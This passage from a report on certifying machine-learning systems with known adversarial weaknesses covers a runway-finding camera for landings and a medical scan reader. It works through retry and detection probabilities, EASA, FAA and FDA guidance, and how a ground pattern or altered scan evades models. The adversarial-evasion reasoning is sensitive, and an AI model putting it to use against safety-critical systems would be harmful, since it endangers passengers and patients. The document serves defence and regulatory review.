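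Multiplying the terms in this chain has drawn criticism. In its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a National Academies committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break down risk, but described risk as a function of the three, not necessarily their product. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods based on the product can be poor guides to spending on defences. One reason is that the terms can depend on each other. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of images from one make of scanner and never on images from another. A test that uses both makes equally will give a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who knows the difference will attack only the first make and succeed 80% of the time. The applicant should therefore report a separate success rate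 for each condition that an attacker can choose.

### Scattered errors and chosen errors

An illustrative example shows why an average error rate can hide an attack. A model reads 100,000 medical scans a year and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong when nobody interferes, which makes about 10 errors scattered among the patients. An attacker whose attack succeeds 40% of the time picks 50 patients and tries once on each. The attacker causes 20 further errors on average:

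$$100{,}000\times\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}=10,\qquad 50\times 0.4=20$$

The model's overall error rate rises only from 0.01% to 0.03%, which might still meet the manufacturer's accuracy requirement. But for each of the 50 patients, the chance of a wrong reading has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10. These errors are probably also more harmful than natural ones. Some natural errors are false alarms that a second test will correct, whereas the attacker can pick patients with cancer and make the model miss their tumours. An applicant who multiplies the number of attacked scans by the average harm of a natural error will underestimate the risk.

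The FDA similarly warns that an attacker might find a way to continuously trigger a software fault that may be acceptable when it appears only occasionally.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that targeted training cuts the success rate on scans from 40% to 5%. With one try per patient, the attacker now causes 2.5 errors on average instead of 20. But an attacker who fails may be able to alter the image slightly and try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

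$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 60, this gives 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The chance of success passes 50% on the fourteenth try. If the attacker can make 60 tries on each of the 50 patients, the attack would succeed on about 48 of them, compared with all 50 before the training, even though the training cut the success rate per try eightfold. Reducing *p* further mostly delays the attacker, who needs about 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance of success, or 60 tries at 5% and 300 at 1%.

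The formula assumes that tries are independent, which may not be true. Many models always give the same answer to the same input, so sending an identical image again achieves nothing. A 5% success rate may mean that one scan in twenty is always vulnerable and the others never are. Sixty tries on one patient's scan would then have the same 5% chance of success as one try. If scans differ in vulnerability but the attacker learns nothing from failing, the true chance can't exceed the formula's figure. An attacker who does learn, like the retrained Go attackers, can have a higher chance than that. To find out which case applies, a tester has to attack the same targets repeatedly and report the results for each target by number of tries.

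Real attackers also face limits on retries. A system that locks out a user after three failed tries would hold the chance at 14% in this example. Detection helps even when it is unreliable. If each failed try has a chance *d* of raising an alarm that ends the attack, an attacker who would otherwise go on indefinitely succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05 and the monitor catches each failed try with probability *d* = 0.2, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 21% chance of succeeding before being caught. The monitor therefore prevents most attacks even though it misses four out of five failed tries. But in the warehouse, a failed attack looks like a truck stopping normally for a person, so nobody has a reason to raise an alarm.

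These limits do little if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone with a copy of the model can make thousands of tries in private and submit only the input that worked. The applicant should limit the count to tries on the live system only if attackers have no copy of the model and attacks built on similar models rarely transfer to it.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

The remaining term is the number of attempts, and analysts disagree about whether anyone can estimate it. They have debated this at length in the case of terrorism. In 2008 a US National Research Council committee objected to how the Department of Homeland Security assigned probabilities to bioterrorist attacks, because terrorists observe defences and adapt to them. Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilities.

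Ezell and colleagues argue that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows. An analyst can estimate the probability of an attack from the present defences and the attackers' known motives and capabilities, then revise it when the defences change. Experts who can't give an absolute probability can often judge which of two attacks is more likely. Ezell and colleagues also think that leaving numbers out only conceals the uncertainty. For example, in 1951 US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them later asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

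Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can react to the estimate. If they learn which attacks the defender considers most likely, they can make that ranking wrong by choosing a different one. Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research before choosing.

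Brown and Cox illustrate this with two possible attacks, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. The defender can guard heavily against one, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts B and puts the whole budget there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and otherwise the attacker switches to A. The expected number of lives saved is then

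$$\text{guarding B only: } 0.6\times 900{,}000=540{,}000$$

$$\text{guarding both: } 0.6\times 800{,}000+0.4\times 0.3\times 800{,}000=576{,}000$$

Targeted training resembles guarding only B, since it concentrates on the attack the developer already knows. Ezell and colleagues advise revising the estimate after each new defence, but this only partly solves the problem, because the attacker does the research afterwards and the defender never sees the result. Brown and Cox recommend considering every probability that fits what the defender knows, and choosing the option whose worst expected loss across those probabilities is smallest.

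A reviewer can also assume that somebody will try the attack instead of estimating how likely that is. The FDA accepts a probability of one, or a reasonable worst case, when a manufacturer has no data on how likely harm is, although it prefers exploitability scores. The FAA takes similar approaches to hazards that don't involve attackers. It sets the probability of meeting ordinary icing conditions at one, and for some rarer conditions without accepted data, applicants must justify any figure below one. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits, because nobody can work out how likely the many evacuation scenarios are, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

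### What each approach does to an approval

The choice between these approaches can change the decision. Suppose the maker of the scan reader will accept at most 15 wrong readings a year. Natural errors account for 10, and after the training each attack succeeds 5% of the time, with one try per patient. A single estimate of 50 attempts a year gives 12.5 wrong readings, so the device passes. A range of 0 to 200 attempts gives between 10 and 20, so the device fails at the upper end. The applicant would have to either show that attempts will not exceed 100 a year or add a control. Brown and Cox note that information has no value if it can't change a decision, so there would be no need to narrow the range if every figure in it led to the same decision.

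A reviewer who assumes that an attack is under way considers the risk to the patient the attacker targets. If the attacker can retry freely, that patient may face a 95% chance of a wrong reading, so the reviewer will probably insist on a safeguard, such as a second reading by a radiologist, however rare attacks are.

This assumption works less well when the reviewer is weighing robustness against ordinary accuracy. Cutting the success rate from 40% to 5% prevents 0.35 wrong readings per attempt. If the same training doubles the natural error rate, it adds 10 wrong readings a year. The training would then cause more errors than it prevents if there were fewer than 29 attempts a year. The reviewer therefore needs at least a rough range for *N*.

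The case for assuming that someone will attempt an attack is much stronger when the harm would be catastrophic. If an attack that can bring down an airliner succeeds 5% of the time, the applicant can meet the 10⁻⁹ limit only if people attempt it less than once in 50 million flight hours. Testing the model cannot show that attempts will be that rare, and a past without attacks is weak evidence of what attackers will do once they know of the weakness. The applicant would need a control outside the model that keeps the aircraft safe when the attack succeeds.

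## Aviation: approval with a known weakness

Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway during an approach and shows the pilot where to fly. Its testers found that a printed pattern laid on the grass makes the model report the runway in the wrong place. The company trained the model on images of the pattern, but an adaptive attack still sometimes succeeds. The company must account for this weakness in a series of assessments designed mainly for accidental faults, and under newer machine learning guidance that is mostly still in draft.

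### Safety assessment and software assurance

The chain starts with a functional hazard assessment. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, it identifies each function on board and what could happen if that function is lost or malfunctions. If the landing system's guidance disappears, the pilot notices and can land by eye or climb away. But if the guidance looks normal and points short of the runway, a pilot in poor visibility may follow it into the ground, so the company has to treat this failure as potentially catastrophic.

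Engineers classify a failure by its effect, not its cause, so the attack doesn't change the classification. Wrong guidance is equally dangerous whether it comes from a printed pattern or a dirty lens. The attack matters later, when the company has to show that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours and has no failure rate to support that claim.

Each component has a development assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be. The level determines how rigorously the company must develop the component. Levels run from E, for components that cannot affect safety, to A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic. SAE's ARP4754, on system development, and ARP4761, on safety assessment, describe the process, and regulators accept both.

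The company could change the architecture by adding a monitor that compares the camera-based position with the position from the aircraft's other navigation instruments and removes the guidance when they disagree. A successful attack would then leave the pilot with no guidance, which is much less dangerous than wrong guidance. ARP4754 also lets a designer combine a level A component with an independent level C component if both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. The model could be the level C component, provided that the monitor doesn't share its weakness, as a second camera running the same model would.

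The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) describes DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, as a set of processes that minimise human errors in design, implementation and verification. Engineers write requirements, trace the code back to them and test it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that machine learning fits this process badly. People design conventional software for other people to read, but a model's internal design comes from training, and nobody can trace it directly to the function's requirements.

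Machine-learning development also clashes with aviation's working methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts its repeated cycles with aviation's fixed phases and documents. The paper cites a review of certification methods that concluded none is sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring in operation and architectural constraints each meet only some of the objectives.

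For the landing system, DO-178C can give confidence that the aircraft's computer runs the network exactly as the company trained it. That doesn't protect against the pattern, which fools the network even when it runs correctly. The Aerospace Industries Association similarly warns that a nearly defect-free implementation of a model is not enough.

### Airworthiness security

Deliberate attacks are assessed separately. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added a rule for large aircraft, CS 25.1319, that requires applicants to protect systems from attacks that could affect safety. In early 2024 the FAA was still imposing the same requirement through special conditions. Applicants usually show compliance by following two standards, ED-202A/DO-326A and ED-203A/DO-356A, each with a European and an American number. The standards explain how to identify threats to an aircraft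 and assign security assurance levels, which resemble the development levels. The highest, level 3, protects against the most severe threats.

EASA sums up the security work as three tasks: identify the risks and vulnerabilities, reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and verify that the protections work. This process suits a residual vulnerability better than the safety assessment does, because it assumes an attacker from the start and doesn't need a failure rate.

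It is less clear whether the rule covers the pattern on the grass. The rule applies to "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which the standards define to exclude physical attacks, and someone who lays a printed sheet beside a runway never connects to the aircraft. A company could therefore argue that the attack falls outside the security assessment. If its safety engineers also leave deliberate acts to the security team, nobody would assess the attack. The better reading is that the rule does cover it, because the attacker has forged the data that the model receives. A reviewer should establish at the start which of the two assessments includes the attack.

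### Can the weakness be an open problem report?

Certified software often contains known bugs. Engineers record each one in a problem report, and a report that nobody has closed by the time of approval is an open problem report. EASA's AMC 20-189 and the FAA's AC 20-189 explain how an applicant can get approval with such reports outstanding. The applicant assesses the effect of each problem and puts it into one of four classes:

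- Significant: the problem could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules.
- Functional: the problem affects a function, but less seriously.
- Process: the developers departed from their planned process, with no possible effect on safety or function.
- Life-cycle data: the fault is in the development documents.

The applicant must then explain why the remaining problems are acceptable, for example because a limit on how crews use the equipment prevents harm.

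A procedure can manage a known fault, as it did with a Boeing 787 bug found after certification. In 2015 the FAA warned that the aircraft's generator control units would all shut down together after 248 days of continuous power, which could cut off its main electrical supply. It ordered airlines to switch the power off regularly while Boeing prepared new software. The procedure worked because engineers knew the exact trigger and airlines could easily avoid it.

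The committee drafting ARP6983/ED-324, the planned standard for machine learning, expects models to use this route too. According to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model can still qualify with open problem reports, provided it counts as correct. But the committee has left information security out of the first version, so it has not endorsed open problem reports for attacks.

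Unlike the 787 bug, a residual vulnerability may never get a report. If the company requires the model to locate the runway correctly in 99.9% of test images, and it does, an engineer could count a mistake on a patterned image among the permitted errors. The engineer could record that mistake as a failure only if the company had written a separate requirement about attacks.

Someone may also find a variant of the trigger pattern that the testers identified, as happened repeatedly with KataGo. The report should therefore describe the whole attack class and base its classification on the worst effect an attacker could cause, not on the effect of that one pattern.

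The company also cannot argue that the triggering conditions are rare, since the attacker creates them. A supplier passes an open report to the system integrator, who passes it to the aircraft manufacturer, so instructions for a working attack could reach many people. The company could keep those details in a restricted security file and state only the attack's effect and the controls against it in the report.

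An authority can still approve a system with a known weakness when the justification relies on a control outside the model, such as a monitor. The monitor limits the worst likely result of an attack to a loss of guidance, which the company can classify and pilots can practise handling. Without it, the open problem would be a possible catastrophic failure that an attacker can trigger at will, and the authority would have good reason to refuse approval.

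### EASA's objectives for attacks on models

EASA gives its most specific advice on such attacks in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project while formal rules are in preparation. Three of its objectives deal with attacks:

- IS-01: The applicant identifies information-security risks that affect safety, including "specific threats introduced by AI/ML usage".
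- IS-02: The applicant documents how it will reduce these risks.
- IS-03: The applicant must "validate and verify the effectiveness of the security controls".

Under IS-01, EASA suggests considering three kinds of attack. In poisoning, the attacker alters data to change what the model learns. In an "oracle" attack, the attacker sends the model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack. EASA describes evasion, the kind that targeted training usually addresses, as a search for "small perturbations leading to large modification of its outputs".

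The reference to small perturbations could mislead an applicant. A sheet on the grass completely changes a few parts of the image, whereas the attacks in research on small perturbations often change every pixel slightly. A company could test only barely visible changes, say it had considered evasion, and still miss the attack its own testers found.

EASA expects applicants to repeat assessment and mitigation "until the residual risk is acceptable", not to remove every vulnerability. The acceptable level depends on the product and its certification rules. EASA also admits that no commonly recognised protection works in all cases and that a model's protection may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It concludes that designers should make these systems resilient and "capable of failing safely and securely" under new kinds of attack. This position supports using a monitor,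 as the landing system does, rather than relying only on another round of training.

The three objectives don't specify how strong the test must be. EASA wants a mix of analysis, "security-oriented robustness testing" and reviews, and for evasion it refers applicants to its guidance on verifying models with adversarial cases. But the objectives set no attacker budget and don't require the tester to adapt the attack after the training. A company could therefore present a fixed-attack test as evidence for IS-03, although the KataGo results are a strong reason for a reviewer to reject that evidence.

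The test should also cover a whole landing approach instead of single images. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network using camera images. They searched for the most likely sequence of small image disturbances that would make the system fail, and their method found failures that needed more likely disturbances than those found by the baseline methods. They point out that a guarantee for individual images does not establish how a controller behaves over many steps, since each steering error changes the next camera image. Because the study simulated taxiing and used digital disturbances, it does not measure how often a printed pattern would succeed during a real landing.

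### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation was due to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

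EASA explained its approach in *Navigating the Runway*, an article in Halldale's aviation training press. The framework covers technical robustness, reducing safety risks and human oversight. It initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be. Safety-related systems may not keep learning in service, so developers must train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled process. Developers must also define performance indicators, watch for deviations in operation and keep records for investigators.

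These limits give some protection against attacks. The cap on criticality reduces the harm an attacker can do, and the ban on learning in service prevents attackers from poisoning the model through in-flight data. But the ban also slows the response to a new attack, because each retrained model has to go through the change process before aircraft can use it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. In the same article, it argues that AI on board should meet the same standards as any other system, that opaque "black box" systems are unsuitable, and that people must remain the only decision-makers. The pilot would then always decide whether to follow the landing system's guidance. This is a safeguard when the pilot can see the runway, but in cloud the pilot has nothing outside to compare the guidance with and needs the monitor or another instrument.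 In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) likewise writes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow the proposed generic specifications in 2026 and apply the framework to the rules of individual aviation domains. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) also scheduled consultation on the second proposal for 2026, with a final decision on the generic specifications in 2027.

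The second proposal had apparently not appeared by September 2026. At the end of May, the only AI proposal on EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, was the first one, NPA 2025-07. The next proposal in the 2026 series, *NPA 2026-02* (2026), is about environmental protection. EASA's September paper for the Asian and Pacific regulators also mentioned only NPA 2025-07.

After the first consultation, EASA published a draft third issue of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. An applicant seeking approval for such a system could no longer count on a pilot in the cockpit to notice a successful attack.

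The first approvals will probably be for more modest systems. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that they may go to systems that warn of a runway overrun, and then to traffic detection. An attacker who fools a warning system can suppress an alert or cause a false one, but the pilot is still flying the aircraft.

### The industry standard and the missing attacks

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details of compliance. For machine learning, the main candidate is ARP6983/ED-324, which a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing since 2019. The first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training, and only up to development assurance level C, which corresponds to major failures. SAE and EUROCAE state that nobody may use it for a component that needs a higher level. The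 landing model would qualify only if an independent monitor lowered its required level to C.

Freezing the model makes testing easier, since the version that testers attack is the version that flies. It also means that every aircraft with the system has the same weakness. Suppose the pattern succeeds on 5% of approaches and 200 aircraft with the system land on that runway each day. One sheet of printed material would then produce about ten wrong readings a day:

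$$200\times 0.05=10$$

The attacker doesn't need to return or try again, because the arriving aircraft supply the attempts.

The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This definition suits natural errors, but an average can hide the errors that an attacker chooses, as with the medical scans. A model could pass every threshold in normal operations and still give ten wrong readings a day at one runway.

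In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body for American manufacturers, complained that the standards bodies were working on unintentional errors but "not considering protections against intentional errors and attacks". It asked the committee to include security guidance in the first version. Without it, the association argued, applicants might be unable to show that their products were free of vulnerabilities affecting safety, and authorities could not approve them. It also pointed out that ground software, such as that for air traffic management, had no equivalent of the airborne security standards.

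The association's list of threats has no separate entry for inputs that make a working model give a wrong answer, which is the attack that adversarial training tries to stop. The list does cover tampering with training data, copying a model to learn how it works, and creating conditions in which the system bypasses the model.

The committee didn't follow the advice. In August 2025 its presentation still listed information security as outside the scope of the first version. The European half of the committee had approved a subgroup on it only that July, about 17 months after the complaint, and the subgroup was still writing its charter.

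Publication has slipped as well. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, and was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A report on information-security concerns has the same target date. Judging by its title, it will assess those concerns rather than set requirements that applicants can comply with. Even if the committee meets both dates, an applicant in early 2027 will have a standard for frozen models that doesn't cover attackers, and only a separate discussion of possible attacks.

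The FAA's research offers no ready method either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The project assessed existing verification methods together with run-time assurance, in which a simpler system monitors the model in operation and takes over if the model behaves incorrectly. The report finds that engineers need better ways to manage a model's uncertainty, and that assurance and certification need significant advances before machine learning can safely support critical functions. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. Because the work ended in 2024, it can't reflect later progress in attacks or defences.

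Until the new standards are published, an applicant has to agree with the authority on the evidence for each project. The existing security standards call for the applicant to verify protections, and the Concept Paper names the attack, but the applicant still has to propose the attacker budget and the adaptive test.

### Known flaws in equipment already flying

Aviation already uses certified equipment that attackers can deceive. The collision-avoidance system TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on two flaws in it. An attacker with suitable radio equipment can make nonexistent aircraft appear on the pilot's display and may trigger an instruction to climb or descend. On aircraft with older transponders, the attacker can also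 pose as a ground station and switch those instructions off.

CISA advised that a newer transponder or ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, would fully remove the second flaw. It had no mitigation for the false-aircraft attack, but TCAS II remained in use. CISA considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they need very specific conditions.

The continued use of TCAS II is the closest precedent for approving a model with a residual vulnerability, but it has limits. TCAS II already prevents collisions, so switching it off to avoid an unlikely attack would expose passengers to a well-known danger. The maker of a new landing aid can't use that argument unless the aid itself prevents accidents. EASA accepts that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, so an applicant could make this case but would have to prove the benefit. CISA's judgement also depends on how hard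 the attacks are today, and cheaper radios or published software could make them easier.

Attackers often deceive satellite navigation by spoofing, which means broadcasting counterfeit signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations professionals, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from 300 in January. The receivers met their certification standards, but those standards were written when few people expected such attacks on airliners. False positions can set off warnings that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and crews who receive many false warnings may respond more slowly to a real one.

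EASA and the FAA have let aircraft keep flying and have issued bulletins that advise airlines to brief crews on affected regions, compare satellite positions with other instruments and stop using the satellite data when it looks wrong. This is possible because aircraft also carry inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own movement, and receivers for ground beacons. A model with a known weakness needs the same backup instruments. The precedent no longer applies if an airport or airline has removed them because the camera made them seem unnecessary.

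When advice is not enough, an authority can issue an airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and expects the same condition in others of that design. A directive can restrict how airlines use the equipment or require a repair by a certain date. In December 2021, for example, the FAA prohibited some landings that depend on radio altimeters where new 5G phone networks might interfere with them. In 2023 it gave airliners until February 2024 to have altimeters that tolerate the interference. The problem arose because the radio environment had changed since the altimeters were certified, not because anyone was attacking them.

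The authority could handle the landing system the same way. After a new attack, it could forbid pilots to use the guidance in poor visibility, then require a retrained model. But a new variant of the attack may defeat the retrained model, as happened with KataGo, so the company would have to run a new adaptive test before the authority could treat the model as a repair. Directives are also public, so the text should describe the restriction without explaining how to make the pattern.

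European law now also requires organisations to look for such threats after approval. Rules called Part-IS make them manage information-security risks that could affect safety. According to EASA, the first regulation took effect on 16 October 2025 and the second on 22 February 2026. The first applies to airports and to the organisations that design and produce aircraft, and the second covers others such as airlines, maintenance companies and training organisations. The company that makes the landing system therefore has to keep track of new attacks, and the airport has a reason to check for objects left beside its runways.

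The attack could easily go unnoticed in fleet-wide averages, because a few wrong readings at one airport hardly change them. The monitor can provide better evidence by recording every disagreement between the camera and the other instruments. Several disagreements on the same runway within a few days would be a reason for the company to send someone to inspect the grass.

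## Medical devices: approval with a known weakness

In the United States, the maker of the scan reader in the earlier examples would apply to the FDA for permission to sell it. The maker knows that an attack on the reader still succeeds 5% of the time, down from 40% before targeted training. In its current guidance on such weaknesses, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure. The maker has to explain what an attacker could do to patients and what limits the harm.

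The details depend on the route to market. A maker whose device resembles one already on sale usually files a 510(k), which must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to the older one. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through a De Novo request, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. The FDA considers cybersecurity in all three. In a 510(k), it looks for vulnerabilities that the older device did not have. In its example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more test data, and would probably find the software not equivalent if the data are inadequate. It could reach the same finding about the scan reader if the reader's model has a weakness that the older device doesn't share.

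### What the law requires

Much of the guidance is advice, so when the FDA writes that a maker "should" do something, the maker may choose another method that satisfies the law. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, however, is binding. Since March 2023 it has applied to submissions for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A scan reader on a hospital network clearly qualifies. The FDA counts even a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect, whether or not the maker meant it to go online.

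| Subject | Section 524B requires | The FDA also recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | Patches on a justified regular cycle for unacceptable ones, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks | A list of all of them, with a risk assessment, the controls and how each was found |
| Monitoring after sale | A plan to find and address vulnerabilities in a reasonable time, including a procedure for disclosing them | Repeated security tests, for example every year, and a timeline for patches |
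| Security of the design | Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | Threat models, fuzz tests and penetration tests |
| Software components | A list of commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | The support status and end-of-support date of each component |

A maker that fails to maintain the security processes or provide the patches commits a prohibited act under federal law. How quickly it must patch depends on whether the risk is controlled. The FDA considers the risk controlled when the remaining risk of patient harm from the vulnerability is acceptably low, and uncontrolled when inadequate mitigations and compensating controls leave that risk unacceptable.

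Whether an AI that reads medical scans can be approved with a known weakness depends heavily on how it is used. If a radiologist independently reads every scan, the maker can argue that a successful attack will rarely harm anyone. If the AI dismisses scans without a human check, an attacker who can retry may well make it miss a chosen patient's tumour. The maker would then be obliged to give its customers a patch as soon as possible.

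Retraining may not provide a patch, as the KataGo results show. The FDA describes a patch as an action that modifies the device's code to address a cyber risk, so other remedies could qualify. The maker could send out an update that withholds every "no tumour" result until a radiologist has confirmed it. This would make the device less useful, but the protection wouldn't depend on the model's ability to resist the next variant of the attack.

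### The weakness in the application

The FDA wants makers to eliminate or mitigate known vulnerabilities in the design. If the design only partly mitigates one, the maker should assess it as a reasonably foreseeable risk. The maker must then consider further controls or transfer the risk to the user, who takes on part of the work of managing it. Classing the vulnerability as a foreseeable risk removes a doubt about ISO/IEC's "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which may not cover misuse by strangers.

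A maker could transfer risk to the hospital, which could agree to restrict who can alter stored images. But the FDA accepts a transfer only when the maker knows all the relevant information about the risk, has assessed it and has communicated it properly. A maker that has only replayed the old attack doesn't know how large a risk it is transferring. The user must also be able to carry out the task, and the FDA suggests including the task in usability tests. A label that tells radiologists to watch for altered images would fail such a test if they can't see the alterations.

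The FDA advises makers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. A good control is for the scanner to add a cryptographic signature to each image and for the reader to reject any image that doesn't match its signature. As long as the keys stay secret, this blocks every alteration between the scanner and the reader, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't protect against changes made before the image is signed, such as ink on a patient's skin in a photograph of a mole, or alterations by malware on the scanner.

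The exploitability rating in the security assessment should cover the whole life of the device. If a penetration tester exploits a vulnerability, the FDA expects that attackers will find it easier to exploit over time. The maker can either assume the worst case from the start or justify a lower rating for the device's entire life.

The scan reader has little room for this. With the earlier figures of 10 natural errors and 50 attempted attacks a year, it stays within its maker's limit of 15 wrong readings as long as the success rate *s* satisfies

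$$10+50s\le 15,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le 0.10$$

The device passes if the attack succeeds 5% of the time. If somebody publishes a better attack that succeeds 11% of the time, the device no longer passes, although neither the device nor the number of attempts has changed.

The FDA also tells makers to design their devices to be free of any vulnerability in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, a US government list of flaws that attackers are already using. The catalog covers identified flaws in named software products, so a weakness in one company's scan-reading model will probably never appear there, even if it is easy to exploit.

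For each known vulnerability, the maker should describe how it was discovered, so that the FDA can judge whether the search was good enough. That description is probably the most useful item in the file for a reviewer of targeted training. A list built from several new searches, each with more effort than the last, is more likely to be complete than one built by retesting old examples.

Ordinary software faults go into a separate list of unresolved anomalies, much like aviation's open problem reports. The FDA wants the maker to assess these for security as well, because an attacker may be able to trigger an occasional fault at will. Suppose the scan reader sometimes misses tumours in images with a faint striped pattern that one type of scanner produces when it overheats. The stripes rarely appear by accident, but anyone who can edit an image can add them.

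Another part of the file covers harm to many patients at once. The FDA asks makers of connected devices to show how they would defend against an attack that compromises several devices together. A weakness in the model could allow such an attack, because every hospital using the same version has the same weakness.

### What the tests have to report

The FDA recommends penetration tests, in which experts try to break into the device. It asks that the report state the testers' independence and expertise, along with the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. If an outside company did the testing, the maker should submit the original report. These items cover part of the attacker budget, but they omit computing power and access to the model, and they do not require testers to retrain an attack against the hardened model. An applicant can add all three to the same report.

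The maker may postpone a fix if it judges the current risk acceptable. It then has to say which version will contain the fix, when that version is due and whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it. A promise to retrain the model is weak evidence unless the maker also says how it will test the retrained model.

The FDA suggests that device makers track the percentage of identified vulnerabilities they have patched and how long each patch took. These measures could make targeted training look more effective than it is. A company that counts every adversarial image as a vulnerability can add ten thousand images to the training data and report nearly all of them as patched within a week. The percentage is informative if the company instead counts attack classes and treats a class as patched only after an adaptive attack has failed.

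### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, gives advice on attacks against models themselves. It lists evasion as a threat and suggests countering it with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs conform to expected patterns. It also asks makers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy from the training.

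The minimum tests in the draft are fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds malformed or unexpected data to a program to see how the program handles it. It can reveal that a corrupted file crashes the scan reader. But an adversarial scan is usually a valid file with the right dimensions and plausible pixel values, so it would pass the input checks. A penetration test could include adversarial scans if the testers know how to make them, but many testers specialize in networks and passwords.

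The draft's cybersecurity section does not recommend testing with adaptive attacks, so a manufacturer could appear to follow its advice on evasion by testing only against fixed attacks. However, the FDA does ask manufacturers to explain why their testing suits the model's risks, and a reviewer could use this to demand more testing.

Other parts of the draft contain good methods for testing ordinary accuracy, but the cybersecurity section doesn't apply them to attacks. The FDA wants independent test data that the developers have not seen, so that they can't adjust the model to it. It also wants success criteria fixed in advance and separate results for different equipment, such as brands of camera, and it recommends studies that compare clinicians working with and without the device. A maker could test attacks in the same way. It could have an independent team build the attacks and keep them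 from the developers, report results for each brand of scanner, and include some attacked scans in the study with radiologists. Including those scans would show how often radiologists catch the model's mistakes, which the maker otherwise has to assume.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the FDA had made finishing the draft one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. Until the draft is final, device makers have the general cybersecurity guidance, the statute and a draft that the agency may still change.

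### Attacks on medical models

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on models that classify tumours from images of tissue. Convolutional networks were highly susceptible, and adversarial training helped only when developers knew precisely which type of attack to expect. Transformers were about as accurate on normal images and far harder to attack. This supports changing the model's design over doing more adversarial training, although the KataGo experiments show that a transformer can seem robust until somebody trains an attack against it.

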